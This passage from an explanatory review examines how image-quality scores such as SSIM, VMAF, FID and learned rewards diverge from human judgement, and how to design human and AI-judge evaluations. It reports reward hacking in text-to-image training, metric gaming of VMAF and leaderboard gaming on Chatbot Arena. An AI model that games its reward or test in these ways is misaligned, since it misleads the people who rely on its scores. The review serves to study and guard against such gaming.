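SSIM fell on all three unfamiliar collections while LPIPS improved. The paper acknowledges the fall only for icons and describes the results for emoji and letters as better on every metric, which its figures contradict. It attributes the fall for icons to their thin black lines on a white background, where a slight misalignment changes many pixel comparisons. This explanation is plausible and consistent with the drop in SSIM that small shifts caused in the brain-scan test of Dohmen and colleagues. But squared error improved on the emoji, so misalignment may not fully explain the fall there. The study included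 no human comparison of the drawings, so it cannot establish whether SSIM or LPIPS was right.

### Scoring every drawing command

A 2026 successor, *IR4RL* (Kaduri, Feingold and colleagues), did include human judges. A single reward for the finished drawing gives equal credit to every command, including those that made the picture worse. *IR4RL* therefore renders the drawing after each completed command and calculates how much the image reward has changed. Commands that improve the match get positive credit, and those that worsen it get negative credit. Some of the credit also goes to earlier tokens, multiplied by 0.9 for each token of distance. The method adds this credit to the usual reward for the finished drawing.

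Without the shrinking factor, the changes in score from any point onwards would add up to the final score minus the score at that point, so a model could gain nothing overall by spoiling a drawing and then repairing it. With a factor of 0.9, earlier changes count for more than later ones, and this is no longer guaranteed. Kaduri and colleagues accept this because the factor makes training less noisy, and 0.9 worked best in their tests.

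The reward was the same normalised pixel error that Rodriguez and colleagues had used, so SSIM was again not used in training. Thirty people made 1,500 forced-choice comparisons on 50 pictures, each between a drawing from the new method and one from one of five alternatives. They chose the drawing that better matched a reference in detail, shape, colour and placement. In the table, SSIM and DINO are simple averages over the two halves of the test collection. DINO compares images using features from a network trained without labels, and higher scores are better.

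| Method | Chosen over the new method | SSIM | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method | – | 0.941 | 0.979 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.4% | 0.896 | 0.968 |
| Same model, reward for the finished drawing only | 26.0% | 0.896 | 0.943 |
| Same model, retrained on its own best drawings | 25.1% | 0.904 | 0.944 |
| InternSVG | 23.7% | 0.904 | 0.919 |
| Same model before this training | 7.3% | 0.888 | 0.873 |

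SSIM and the participants both ranked the new method first and the untrained version last. SSIM was much less useful for ranking the four methods in between. In the participants' comparisons with the new method, Gemini 3 Flash did far better than InternSVG, but its SSIM was lower. DINO gave the same order as the participants, except for two methods that were practically tied on both measures. The order in the middle is indirect evidence, because participants never compared the alternatives with each other and the scores cover the whole collection rather than the 50 pictures.

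The new method also produced shorter code, even without a reward for length. To check whether length explained its advantage, the team added the length reward of Rodriguez and colleagues to the version that scored only finished drawings. A moderate weight shortened the code and improved several similarity scores. Higher weights shortened it further but damaged the drawings.

*RefineSVG* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) removed the incentive for extreme shortness in a different way. Its length reward is at its maximum for any program up to 1.5 times the length of the reference and falls to zero at three times, so shortening an already compact program does not increase the reward. The model also receives its first attempt alongside the target and a map of the differences, and can correct the code once. For the larger of two models, average length fell from 8,910 tokens to 634, while SSIM rose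 from 0.41 to 0.71.

Liu and colleagues trained on squared error, DINO similarity and code length, and used SSIM only to report results. Without human ratings, some of their comparisons are hard to interpret. When they left out the stage that teaches the smaller model to correct its code, SSIM fell from 0.664 to 0.625 and DINO from 0.887 to 0.789. But LPIPS improved from 0.240 to 0.213, so which version ranks higher depends on the score used.

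### A student experiment with SSIM as the reward

In a small 2026 project for a Stanford course on reinforcement learning, three students retrained SketchRNN, a model that draws sketches one stroke at a time, to draw better owls. One version used SSIM as its reward, comparing each sketch with a single fixed picture of an owl. Two others used CLIP to measure whether the sketch looked more like an owl than a cat, dog, fish or other bird. One of these scored only the finished sketch, and the other also scored it every 25 strokes.

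The students then ran a separate classifier on 2,000 sketches from each version. It recognised 97.7% of the original model's sketches as owls, but only 86.0% of those from the SSIM version. The CLIP versions reached 99.1% with a single score and 96.4% with repeated scores. The students write that the SSIM sketches have chaotic body shapes and lack features such as eyes.

A fixed target suits the task poorly, since a good owl in another pose would get a low SSIM. The students also did not report SSIM after training, so the score may never have risen, in which case the experiment would show unsuccessful training rather than reward hacking. Their results were also unstable. In a further comparison of 500 sketches per setting, the version with repeated CLIP scores reached only 76.8%, although the same nominal setting had earlier given 96.4%. That difference is larger than the one between SSIM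 and the original model.

The classifier's rate of 96.4% was slightly below the original model's, which shows at most that the sketches remained recognisable. The students nevertheless conclude that the classifier confirmed a real improvement from repeated CLIP scores.

### Super-resolution

SSIM has a longer history in super-resolution, where its scores differ much more clearly from human ratings. In 2017, Christian Ledig and colleagues introduced SRGAN, a network that enlarges photographs to four times their width and height. They trained it with an adversarial loss and a loss based on VGG features. For comparison, they trained a similar network, SRResNet, on squared error. Twenty-six people rated the results from 1 to 5.

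| Method, tested on 100 photographs | SSIM | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interpolation | 0.694 | 1.47 |
| SRResNet | 0.762 | 2.29 |
| SRGAN | 0.669 | 3.56 |
| Original photographs | 1 | 4.46 |

SRGAN had the lowest SSIM of the three methods but by far the best ratings. A team selecting by SSIM would have chosen even ordinary interpolation, which people rated worst, over SRGAN. Neither network was trained on SSIM, so the failure was in using SSIM to select a method, not in using it as a loss. The perception-distortion trade-off predicts this kind of conflict.

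In 2025, Zhang, Wang and colleagues also combined learned metrics with an adversarial loss in super-resolution experiments. They didn't use human judges, so the human ratings of SRGAN's images remain more direct evidence of how such images look.

### Video encoders and VMAF

Video compression can be tuned for either SSIM or appearance. An encoder such as x264 has to discard some detail to limit file size. By default, x264 uses psychovisual optimisation, which is designed to preserve the amount of texture in a scene even if the fine pattern no longer matches the original exactly. Film grain then still looks like grain, but SSIM penalises the mismatch, as it did with the invented texture in the patch of hair.

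x264 therefore has a separate SSIM setting. It turns psychovisual optimisation off and distributes the data between parts of the frame in a way that favours the score. The optimised score in this case is SSIM itself. The setting is useful to engineers who want to compare encoders on SSIM, and FFmpeg's encoding guide advises ordinary users to ignore it because it exists only for codec development. A company that chose its settings automatically by SSIM could end up using it for its viewers.

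Many streaming companies now use VMAF, a full-reference metric that Netflix developed. It combines several simpler measurements using a model fitted to viewers' ratings. Extra contrast and sharpness can raise the score, so changes applied before compression can inflate it. *Hacking VMAF and VMAF NEG*, a 2021 paper by Siniukov and colleagues, describes a program that searched for processing settings that would raise VMAF, and increased it by up to 218.8%. In a comparison by human viewers, most of the processing methods left visual quality unchanged or made it worse.

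Netflix had already released VMAF NEG, a variant that limits how much such enhancement can raise the score, but the same approach still raised it by up to 23.6%. In earlier experiments, the same research group had found contrast changes that increased VMAF while barely lowering SSIM, so checking SSIM as well would not have exposed the manipulation.

### Text-to-image models and learned rewards

A text-to-image model can draw a written request in countless acceptable ways, so developers replace the reference image with a learned reward. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the image generator Janus-Pro with three such rewards:

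- HPS predicts which images people prefer.
- GDino uses an object detector to check whether the image contains the requested objects.
- ORM uses a vision-language model to judge whether the image matches the request.

They also tried HPS and GDino together. Each reward mainly raised the scores that measured something similar. Training on GDino or ORM raised that reward but lowered predicted human preference and aesthetic quality. Training on HPS raised HPS and aesthetic scores but made the images match their prompts less closely. Three broader scores did not rise consistently under any reward. The scores began to collapse soon after 1,200 training steps with HPS.

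HPS also led to unrealistically bright colours, while GDino and ORM led to simple scenes dominated by the requested objects. Distorted shapes appeared under every reward, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. GDino, an object detector, can still find a bent racket, so it is unlikely to penalise the distortion.

To test whether the rewards could detect these faults, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images, each pair generated from the same prompt. People had labelled one image in each pair as free of artefacts and the other as flawed. HPS scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs and lower in 94, little better than chance. GDino gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, and ORM did so in 149. An aesthetic score was higher for the flawed image in more than half of the pairs. Training a model on these rewards therefore did almost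 nothing to discourage artefacts.

#### A reward for images without artefacts

The proposed remedy, ArtifactReward, uses a vision-language model to answer whether an image contains unrealistic artefacts. The reward is the probability that the model answers "no", divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". The team improved the wording of the question with an automatic search, using about 200 labelled images. The final version scored the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs and tied on two, for an accuracy of 0.80. If the search used some of the same images, that figure is too high.

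The next test added ArtifactReward to the original rewards during training. The table shows results for the larger version of Janus-Pro on a set of prompts. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored the images, and higher scores are better.

| Training reward | Match with request | Realism | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| HPS + ArtifactReward | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
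| GDino | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| GDino + ArtifactReward | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| ORM | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| ORM + ArtifactReward | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

Optimising for HPS made the images prettier but less realistic, and optimising for GDino also reduced realism. ORM improved all three of GPT-4o's scores, so optimising an imperfect reward did not always do harm. The evidence for this is stronger with the smaller version of Janus-Pro, where every reward raised all three scores. Its images were poorer to begin with, which left more room for improvement, much as in the autoencoder experiments of Snell and colleagues.

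Adding ArtifactReward increased realism for both versions of the generator and under every reward. Aesthetic scores usually fell, which the team attributes to less exaggerated colour. A few other scores also did not improve. On a second test collection, for instance, the larger generator's perceptual score fell from 0.462 to 0.456 when the team added ArtifactReward to HPS and GDino.

All these judges were automated models different from the one inside ArtifactReward, which makes it less likely that the generator merely learned to score well with that model. But no people compared the images produced with and without ArtifactReward. The new reward is also a proxy, and longer training could produce artefacts that it does not detect.

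### Pushing a realism score to extremes

The Fréchet inception distance (FID), which uses a neural network's features to compare two collections of images, has been the standard score for image generators for nearly a decade. Developers normally use it only to choose between finished generators. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, used it as a training loss instead. They optimised FID rather than SSIM, and ran most of their tests on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

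FID summarises each collection by the average of its features, μ, and by how the features vary together, Σ. With *r* for real images and *o* for the generator's output, the formula is:

FID = |μᵣ − μₒ|² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σₒ − 2(ΣᵣΣₒ)^½)

A reliable estimate of the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) takes tens of thousands of images, far more than a computer can normally use in one training step. Yang and colleagues solved this by keeping running averages over many steps and adjusting the generator using only the latest 1,024 images. Estimating FID from those 1,024 images alone worsened the score from 3.31 to 3.84, while using the running averages improved it to 0.81.

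The generator's images scored better than the real photographs that ImageNet sets aside for testing, which have an FID of 1.68, although people can still tell the two apart. To show how large this mismatch between score and quality could become, the team also trained a generator on FID's underlying network to optimise the inception score, using a learning rate 100 times the usual one. The inception score is an older measure based on how confidently the same network classifies the images. The resulting images had an inception score of 660, compared with 232 for real photographs, and an FID of 2.09, but they had clear artefacts and unnatural colours.

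This was a deliberate stress test, and ordinary training on FID did improve the images. But the team did not think the generator with the lowest FID produced the best-looking images. Generators trained on the features of newer networks produced better-formed objects despite a worse FID.

#### Six networks instead of one

The team therefore proposed a broader score, FDr⁶, which measures the same kind of distance with six networks. For each network, it divides the generated images' distance from the training photographs by the real test photographs' distance from the training photographs, then averages the six ratios. Real test photographs score exactly 1, and lower is better.

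| Generator | FID | Inception score | FDr⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real test photographs | 1.68 | 232 | 1.00 |
| Before extra training | 3.31 | 255 | 13.70 |
| Trained on FID | 0.81 | 295 | 10.81 |
| Trained on SigLIP features | 7.71 | 399 | 5.85 |
| Trained on three networks | 0.94 | 308 | 4.20 |
| Stress test | 2.09 | 660 | 50.66 |

FID alone would have ranked the stress test above the original generator, but FDr⁶ revealed the problem. FDr⁶ also revealed a less obvious failure. When the team calculated the statistics from 500,000 stored images, many from outdated versions of the generator, FID improved to 1.22 but FDr⁶ worsened to 17.67.

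Training on three of the six networks in FDr⁶ naturally improves the score. CLIP is a better check because it is part of FDr⁶, but these generators never trained on it. Its ratio fell from 23.30 to 9.81 after training on three networks, but only to 21.07 after training on FID. The gains from the broader objective therefore carried over to a network not used in training.

Yang and colleagues were concerned that they had only found "a broader but still hackable automatic metric", so they also asked people. Seventeen participants cast 2,929 votes between grids of nine images, without knowing which generator had made them. For all three types of generator tested, they preferred the images made after the extra training. They still preferred real photographs to images from the most successful generator, despite its FID of 0.77.

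The votes confirm that training on several networks improved the images. Every retrained generator in the human study had used the three-network loss, so the study did not test whether the generator with the lowest FID looked worse than its rivals. The evidence that it did comes from the team's own inspection and FDr⁶.

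## Designing a human evaluation that the optimiser has not seen

Yang and colleagues collected votes that no generator had trained on, so the votes were independent evidence. A team loses that independence if it keeps asking people for votes and revising its pipeline after each round.

### What to hold out

The test images should come from patients, scenes or drawings that played no part in training, choosing a checkpoint or searching over settings. The team should settle which versions to compare before it produces the test outputs, so that nobody can pick flattering examples.

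The raters' answers need the same protection, because selection on noise affects human votes as well as SSIM. Suppose a team makes 20 versions, all as good as the original, and has people compare each one with the original 200 times. The share of wins will vary around 50% with a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points, so the highest-scoring version will win about 57% of its comparisons on average. The team would then release that version because the human study appeared to show an improvement, even though it is no better than the original.

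Over many rounds, the pipeline can also adapt to what a particular panel notices in a few seconds, such as strong colours. Human preference then becomes another proxy metric like SSIM, but slower to measure.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, analysed mathematically how repeated use of a held-out set leads to overfitting. Their remedy, Thresholdout, is a program that controls developers' access to the held-out data. If a result on the training data roughly matches the result on the held-out data, the developers receive only a confirmation. If it doesn't, they receive the held-out result with random noise added. A confirmation reveals very little about the held-out data, so the developers can check many more results before they overfit.

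A few hundred human judgements are too few for strong guarantees of this kind, but a team can still apply the principle. Someone outside the project could run the study and report only whether the new version passed a threshold set in advance.

Public contests have the same weakness. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), some companies could test many private variants and publish only the best result, and Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models. The researchers, some of whom had entered their own models, submitted one model twice under different names. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error overlapped, so a company that published only the higher score would have gained those places by luck.

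Choosing when to stop collecting answers can also bias the result. If a team checks the results five times at equal intervals and stops as soon as the difference is significant at the 5% level, its risk of finding a difference where none exists rises from 5% to about 14%. Before collecting answers, the team should fix the question, the rules for excluding participants, and either the number of comparisons or a statistical method that allows for early checks.

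### Choices, ratings and tasks

Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, recommend forced-choice comparisons because they are simple for non-experts and generally detect smaller differences than ratings do. They advise making people choose even when they see no difference, because allowing ties complicates the analysis. The wording of the question matters because the image that looks better may not be the one closer to the reference.

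The main alternative is to have people rate each image from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent) and average the ratings into a mean opinion score. People use such scales differently, and the same person may use them differently on another day. The ratings for the LIVE photographs came from seven sessions, and further experiments were needed to put them on a common scale.

Naderi and Cutler (2025), in *Comparative Study of Subjective Video Quality Assessment Test Methods in Crowdsourcing*, measured how much accuracy is lost by using a cheaper rating method. Some participants rated single video clips, while others rated a clip relative to its reference. Single ratings took about half the time and money. For five important pairs of compression settings, the researchers then had people choose directly between the two clips. For good-quality videos, the relative ratings agreed with these choices on all five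 pairs, but the single ratings agreed on only two. For lower-quality videos, the relative ratings agreed on three and the single ratings on one. Five pairs is a small sample, but the method clearly affected the practical advice. For good high-definition video, quality appeared to stop improving at 8.0 megabits per second in the single ratings and at 4.9 in the relative ratings.

Medical images need expert reader studies because a specialist may recognise errors that other people would accept, such as a false blood vessel. Readers should first decide from the output alone, as they would at work, and only then see the reference. *VisionQ* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI judges, used this two-step design with two human raters who knew the field. On 79 questions, seeing the reference raised one rater's agreement with the expected answer from 58% to 65% and the other's from 43%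 to 56%.

Experts' ratings of an image may not match how well they perform a task with it. In the prostate MRI study by van Lohuizen and colleagues, radiologists rated the faster scans slightly higher but may have detected cancer less well on them. If an image is meant for a specific task, the most direct test is to measure how well people or programs perform that task with it, for example by counting the lesions they find. This takes more work because somebody has to establish the right answers.

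### Turning choices into a ranking

Ding and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model to turn forced choices into scores. Webb and Picinali (2025), in *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation*, give its formula for the probability that people choose version *i* over version *j*, where *s* is a version's score:

P(*i* beats *j*) = e^*s*ᵢ / (e^*s*ᵢ + e^*s*ⱼ)

Only the difference between two versions' scores matters, and it equals ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is the probability that people choose the first version over the second. Suppose people compare version 2 of a pipeline with version 1 in 200 trials and choose version 2 in 140 of them, or 70%. Version 2's score is then higher by ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. If people choose version 3 over version 2 in 120 of 200 trials, or 60%, its score is about 0.41 higher again. With version 1 set to 0, the scores are 0, 0.85 and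 1.25. The model predicts that people would choose version 3 over version 1 about 78% of the time, although nobody has compared those two directly.

If people do compare versions 1 and 3, a program finds the scores that make all the results together most probable. The choices may be circular, with version 1 beating version 3, and then no single scale describes them properly. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk explain that this usually happens when images differ in several respects and people attend to different ones in different comparisons. The method also needs some disagreement, because if everyone chooses the same version, the size of its lead cannot be estimated.

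Comparing every pair of *n* versions takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, or 45 for ten versions. Webb and Picinali simulated several ways of choosing a smaller set of pairs. Pairing versions with similar current scores worked well, but repeated knockout tournaments were no better than choosing pairs at random.

### Blinding, order and attention checks

Participants should not know which version made an image, and neither should anyone who decides whether to exclude their answers. The testing program should randomly choose which output appears on the left and which on the right, and vary the order of the images. Otherwise, tiredness or a habit of choosing one side could favour one version.

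The International Telecommunication Union publishes a standard for viewing tests of television pictures. ITU (2023) recommends using at least 15 observers who were not directly involved in developing the system, and labelling studies with fewer observers "informal". It also recommends checking participants' eyesight and colour vision, limiting sessions to half an hour, and discarding the ratings of about five practice images at the start.

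Online studies need attention checks as well. The usual check is a pair with an obvious answer, but participants may pass it without looking. *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (Naderi and Cutler, 2025) reports a retest of 26 suspicious workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Fifteen passed three versions of the checks but failed a fourth, in which the damaged videos had larger files than the originals, apparently because they had been choosing by file size.

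This behaviour had badly distorted the results. With the old checks, lightly compressed videos scored 1.9 points below the originals on a scale from −3 to 3. With checks that could not be identified by file size, the difference was only 0.1, which fits the expectation that such compression is invisible.

Many workers on Mechanical Turk also viewed the videos through a remote connection to another computer, which compresses the picture again. Naderi and Cutler detected such a connection at least once for 68% of 1,834 Mechanical Turk workers, compared with 3% of 3,180 participants on Prolific.

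AI agents could also answer in place of people. In *Brief Commentary*, researchers set 526 AI agents to complete surveys. Ordinary attention checks caught 2.3% of them, while visual puzzles aimed at the models' weaknesses caught 97.1%. Such agents may still be uncommon in real studies. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports on a study that found probable non-human text in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, but in about 16% of 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. Prolific funded the study and built the detector, which it has not let outside researchers test.

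### Finding rare failures

A random sample can miss a serious but rare error. If a pipeline adds a false structure to 1% of its images, a sample of 100 will contain none of the affected images 37% of the time. A team needs to sample 299 images for a 95% chance of including at least one affected image, and raters could still overlook the error.

The test should include extra cases that are difficult, such as small lesions, metal implants or fine text. The ITU calls such material essential because results on easy images cannot predict performance on hard ones. The team should choose these cases without using the score it has been optimising, since that score may not detect the failures the test is meant to find.

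The evaluation should report results for ordinary and difficult images separately. Suppose people choose the new version 60% of the time on ordinary images and 30% of the time on difficult ones, and each group makes up half the test. The simple average is 45%. If difficult images make up only 5% of real use, the average weighted by real use is 58.5%, but the 30% could still be a good reason to reject the new version.

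### How many comparisons are enough

Let *p* be the true share of comparisons that the better version would win. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference from 50% with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of independent comparisons is approximately:

*n* = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)))² / (*p* − 0.5)²

| True preference | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
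| 60% | 190 |
| 75% | 29 |

Halving the distance between the true preference rate and 50% roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed. The Prolific study measured a 52.1% preference for one of its two best models over the other. If that was the true rate, a reliable test of the difference would have needed about 4,400 comparisons.

These numbers are valid only if the answers are independent, but repeated judgements of the same image are not. If one version blurs the face in a photograph, nearly everyone will choose the other version. Asking more people about that photograph gives a more accurate result for it, but provides little information about other images. One person's answers are also related, because they reflect the same taste and screen.

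For answers that share an image, a common approximation is:

effective number = total answers / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

Here *m* is the number of answers per image and ρ is the correlation between them. If 20 people judge the same 40 pairs and ρ is 0.2, the 800 answers carry only as much information as about 167 independent ones, which is too few to detect even a 60% preference reliably. With 40 pairs, the effective number can't exceed 200 however many people take part, so adding images is usually better than collecting more answers about each one.

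The margin of error has to reflect this too. A simple method is to recalculate the result many times, each time randomly resampling whole images, with all the answers about an image kept together, and resampling participants in the same way. Vu and colleagues did something similar by resampling the papers their images came from rather than individual questions.

### Finding where score and preference part

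A team can check whether tuning has stopped helping by plotting SSIM and human preference for successive versions of the pipeline. The table extends the invented example above to five versions.

| Version | SSIM | Wins against previous version | Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | – | 0 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 140 of 200 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 120 of 200 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 100 of 200 | 1.25 |
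| 5 | 0.92 | 80 of 200 | 0.85 |

SSIM rises throughout, but preference stops rising after version 3 and then falls. If the team had compared only the first and last versions, it would have seen both measures improve and missed the decline. The team can now examine what changed after version 3, such as an added smoothing filter. It should confirm the choice of version 3 with new images and raters.

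Errors build up along a chain of comparisons. If the answers are independent, the 95% interval for version 5's lead over version 1 runs from about 0.3 to 1.4. Comparing some distant versions directly would narrow this interval.

Versions 3 and 4 tied, but one could still be modestly better than the other, because 100 wins out of 200 gives a 95% interval of 43% to 57%. To claim that two versions are practically equal, a team must decide how large a difference would matter and then show that the whole interval lies within those limits. If the limits are 45% and 55% and the versions really are equal, about 1,050 independent comparisons give an 80% chance of showing this.

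An even split can also hide strong preferences in opposite directions. People might prefer version 4 for landscapes and version 3 for faces, so the team should check the results for each type of image before treating the versions as interchangeable.

### The call for human-centred evaluation

The position paper *Evaluation of Visual Processing Should Be Human-Centered, Not Metric-Centered* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, March 2026) argues that human judgement should be the main standard for images intended for people to look at. It examines 26 image restoration models from 2014 to 2025. The original papers reported SSIM for 84.6% of the models and a user study for only 19.2%.

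They also compared automatic scores with human win rates for three generations of restoration methods. The oldest minimise pixel errors, the next use adversarial training, and the newest are diffusion models, which build an image by gradually removing noise. PSNR and SSIM generally fell from one generation to the next, although people increasingly preferred the results. LPIPS scores improved from the first generation to the second, but were worse for diffusion models than for the adversarial ones. Newer scores that need no reference image followed human preference more closely, but simple sharpening could inflate them.

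A single overall score from human raters can also be misleading. Participants judged the diffusion model SUPIR at least as good as HAT, an older type of network, in 83.5% of all comparisons. But they judged HAT at least as good as SUPIR in 77.7% of comparisons of hand-drawn pictures and 66.6% of those of cartoons and comics. Yu and colleagues therefore want leaderboards to report results separately for each kind of image. They also propose a public website for blind comparisons, modelled on Chatbot Arena.

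The evidence for a gap between SSIM and preference is convincing and agrees with the earlier ratings of SRGAN. The paper is a less reliable guide to which methods are best, since some of its authors developed SUPIR. It also cites the popularity of one model's code as a sign of quality, which is weak evidence because people may choose software for its convenience or price.

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that human evaluation costs money and takes time, and that raters disagree. The cost depends mostly on who the raters are and how often the team needs them. At ten seconds each, 780 comparisons take a little over two hours of viewing, which is affordable for ordinary photographs. At the same rate, testing 100 changes from an agent's overnight search would take more than 200 hours, and radiologists' time is far more expensive. Teams therefore still need automatic scores during the search, with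 human tests at a few planned points.

Average ratings can be reliable even when individuals disagree. Naderi and Cutler repeated a video comparison test five times on each of two platforms, with different participants every time. On both platforms, the average scores for each kind and strength of damage correlated at 0.99 between repeats. Much of that damage was easy to see, so ratings of subtle differences would be harder to reproduce. Participants on the two platforms differed in how strongly they objected to frozen frames.

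A harder objection is that people may agree on an image that is attractive but wrong. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues similarly that preference leaderboards for language models seem to measure how persuasive answers are to typical users rather than how well models handle long and consequential tasks. A realistic hallucination in an image could win a blind vote, particularly if voters never see the reference. Yu and colleagues exempt medical imaging and other safety-critical fields from their proposal for a similar reason. In other fields, asking raters about appearance and accuracy separately would help, provided they can check accuracy.

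A public voting site would also be a target for optimisation. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, researchers trained a language model on varying amounts of data from Chatbot Arena. Its win rate against a fixed rival on similar questions rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training set, while its score on a general knowledge test fell slightly. An AI judge decided the wins, so the result is indirect evidence about human votes.

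### Vision-language models as judges

Vision-language models could make frequent testing much cheaper if their choices matched people's. Mehmood, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data*, gave six models the same kind of forced choices that 20 people had made about photographs of ten scenes, each processed by seven programs. For overall preference, the rank correlation between a model's ordering of the programs and people's ranged from 0.54 to 0.86. With so few programs to rank, only the highest value, from GPT-5.2, was statistically significant.

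A model can judge images consistently and still disagree with people. When the researchers repeated the question about contrast, Claude Opus 4.6 varied its answers for only 1.9% of pairs, but its judgements of contrast had a correlation of 0.54 with people's. Agreement with people was generally better when they saw larger differences between the images, so a model judge is less useful late in tuning, when successive versions look very similar. Mehmood and colleagues consider the models suitable for quick screening but not as replacements for human tests.

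Vu and colleagues ran a larger test with 21 judges. They took 309 comparisons from computer vision papers and asked which output was best on a particular criterion, such as sharpness. The expected answer was the output that the source paper presented as best. The strongest judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave the expected answer 68.6% of the time, compared with 32.2% for guessing. They then changed the test to find out what the judges relied on. The table gives results for four of the judges, from a separate run.

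| Judge | Agreement with authors | Without the criterion | With blank images | Same choice in every order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 63.8% | 31.1% | 64.7% |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 61.2% | 52.4% | 30.4% | 51.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 56.0% | 51.8% | 26.9% | 51.5% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 45.6% | 39.5% | 29.8% | 20.4% |

The judges clearly used the images, but the criterion made little difference to their choices. Most of their agreement remained when the researchers asked only which output was better overall. An answer about "sharpness" from such a judge may therefore be little more than a general preference. Rearranging the options also changed many choices, so a single answer is unreliable.

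The authors' claims are an imperfect standard because the claimed winner was always their own method or a variant of it. Two human raters answered 126 of the questions. On the 88 where both made a choice, one agreed with the authors 62.5% of the time and the other 68.2%, about as often as the best judge did over the full set. On the 47 questions where both raters chose the authors' winner, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose something else about a fifth of the time.

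Model judges can also miss small defects. *Agentic Retoucher for Text-To-Image Generation*, by Shen, Liang and colleagues, shows a model accepting a portrait with six fingers even after the hand had been pointed out to it. This is an example rather than an error rate, but SSIM also tends to miss local faults of this kind. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) reports that models judging written answers about images were barely more accurate when they could see the image, and that they favoured informative answers over correct ones. The blank-image test suggests that this is less of a problem when the judge has only images to compare.

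Newer models have replaced the ones in these tests and may do better. A team can test a current judge by having people compare a few hundred outputs from its own pipeline, then checking how often the judge agrees with them when given the options in both orders. Vu and colleagues also reduced the effect of order by training a small model on every order of the options. This raised its accuracy on new papers from 50.4% to 61.0%, although naming the criterion still added little.

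If a search keeps the versions that an AI judge prefers, that judge becomes a proxy metric too. A second AI judge may not expose its mistakes. On ten of the questions, none of the 21 judges chose the authors' winner, and typically 17 of them chose the same alternative. Human raters had answered six of those ten. On four of the six, at least one rater sided with the judges, so some of the judges' shared answers may have been right. On the other two, no rater did, and only these human answers showed that the judges might all be wrong.
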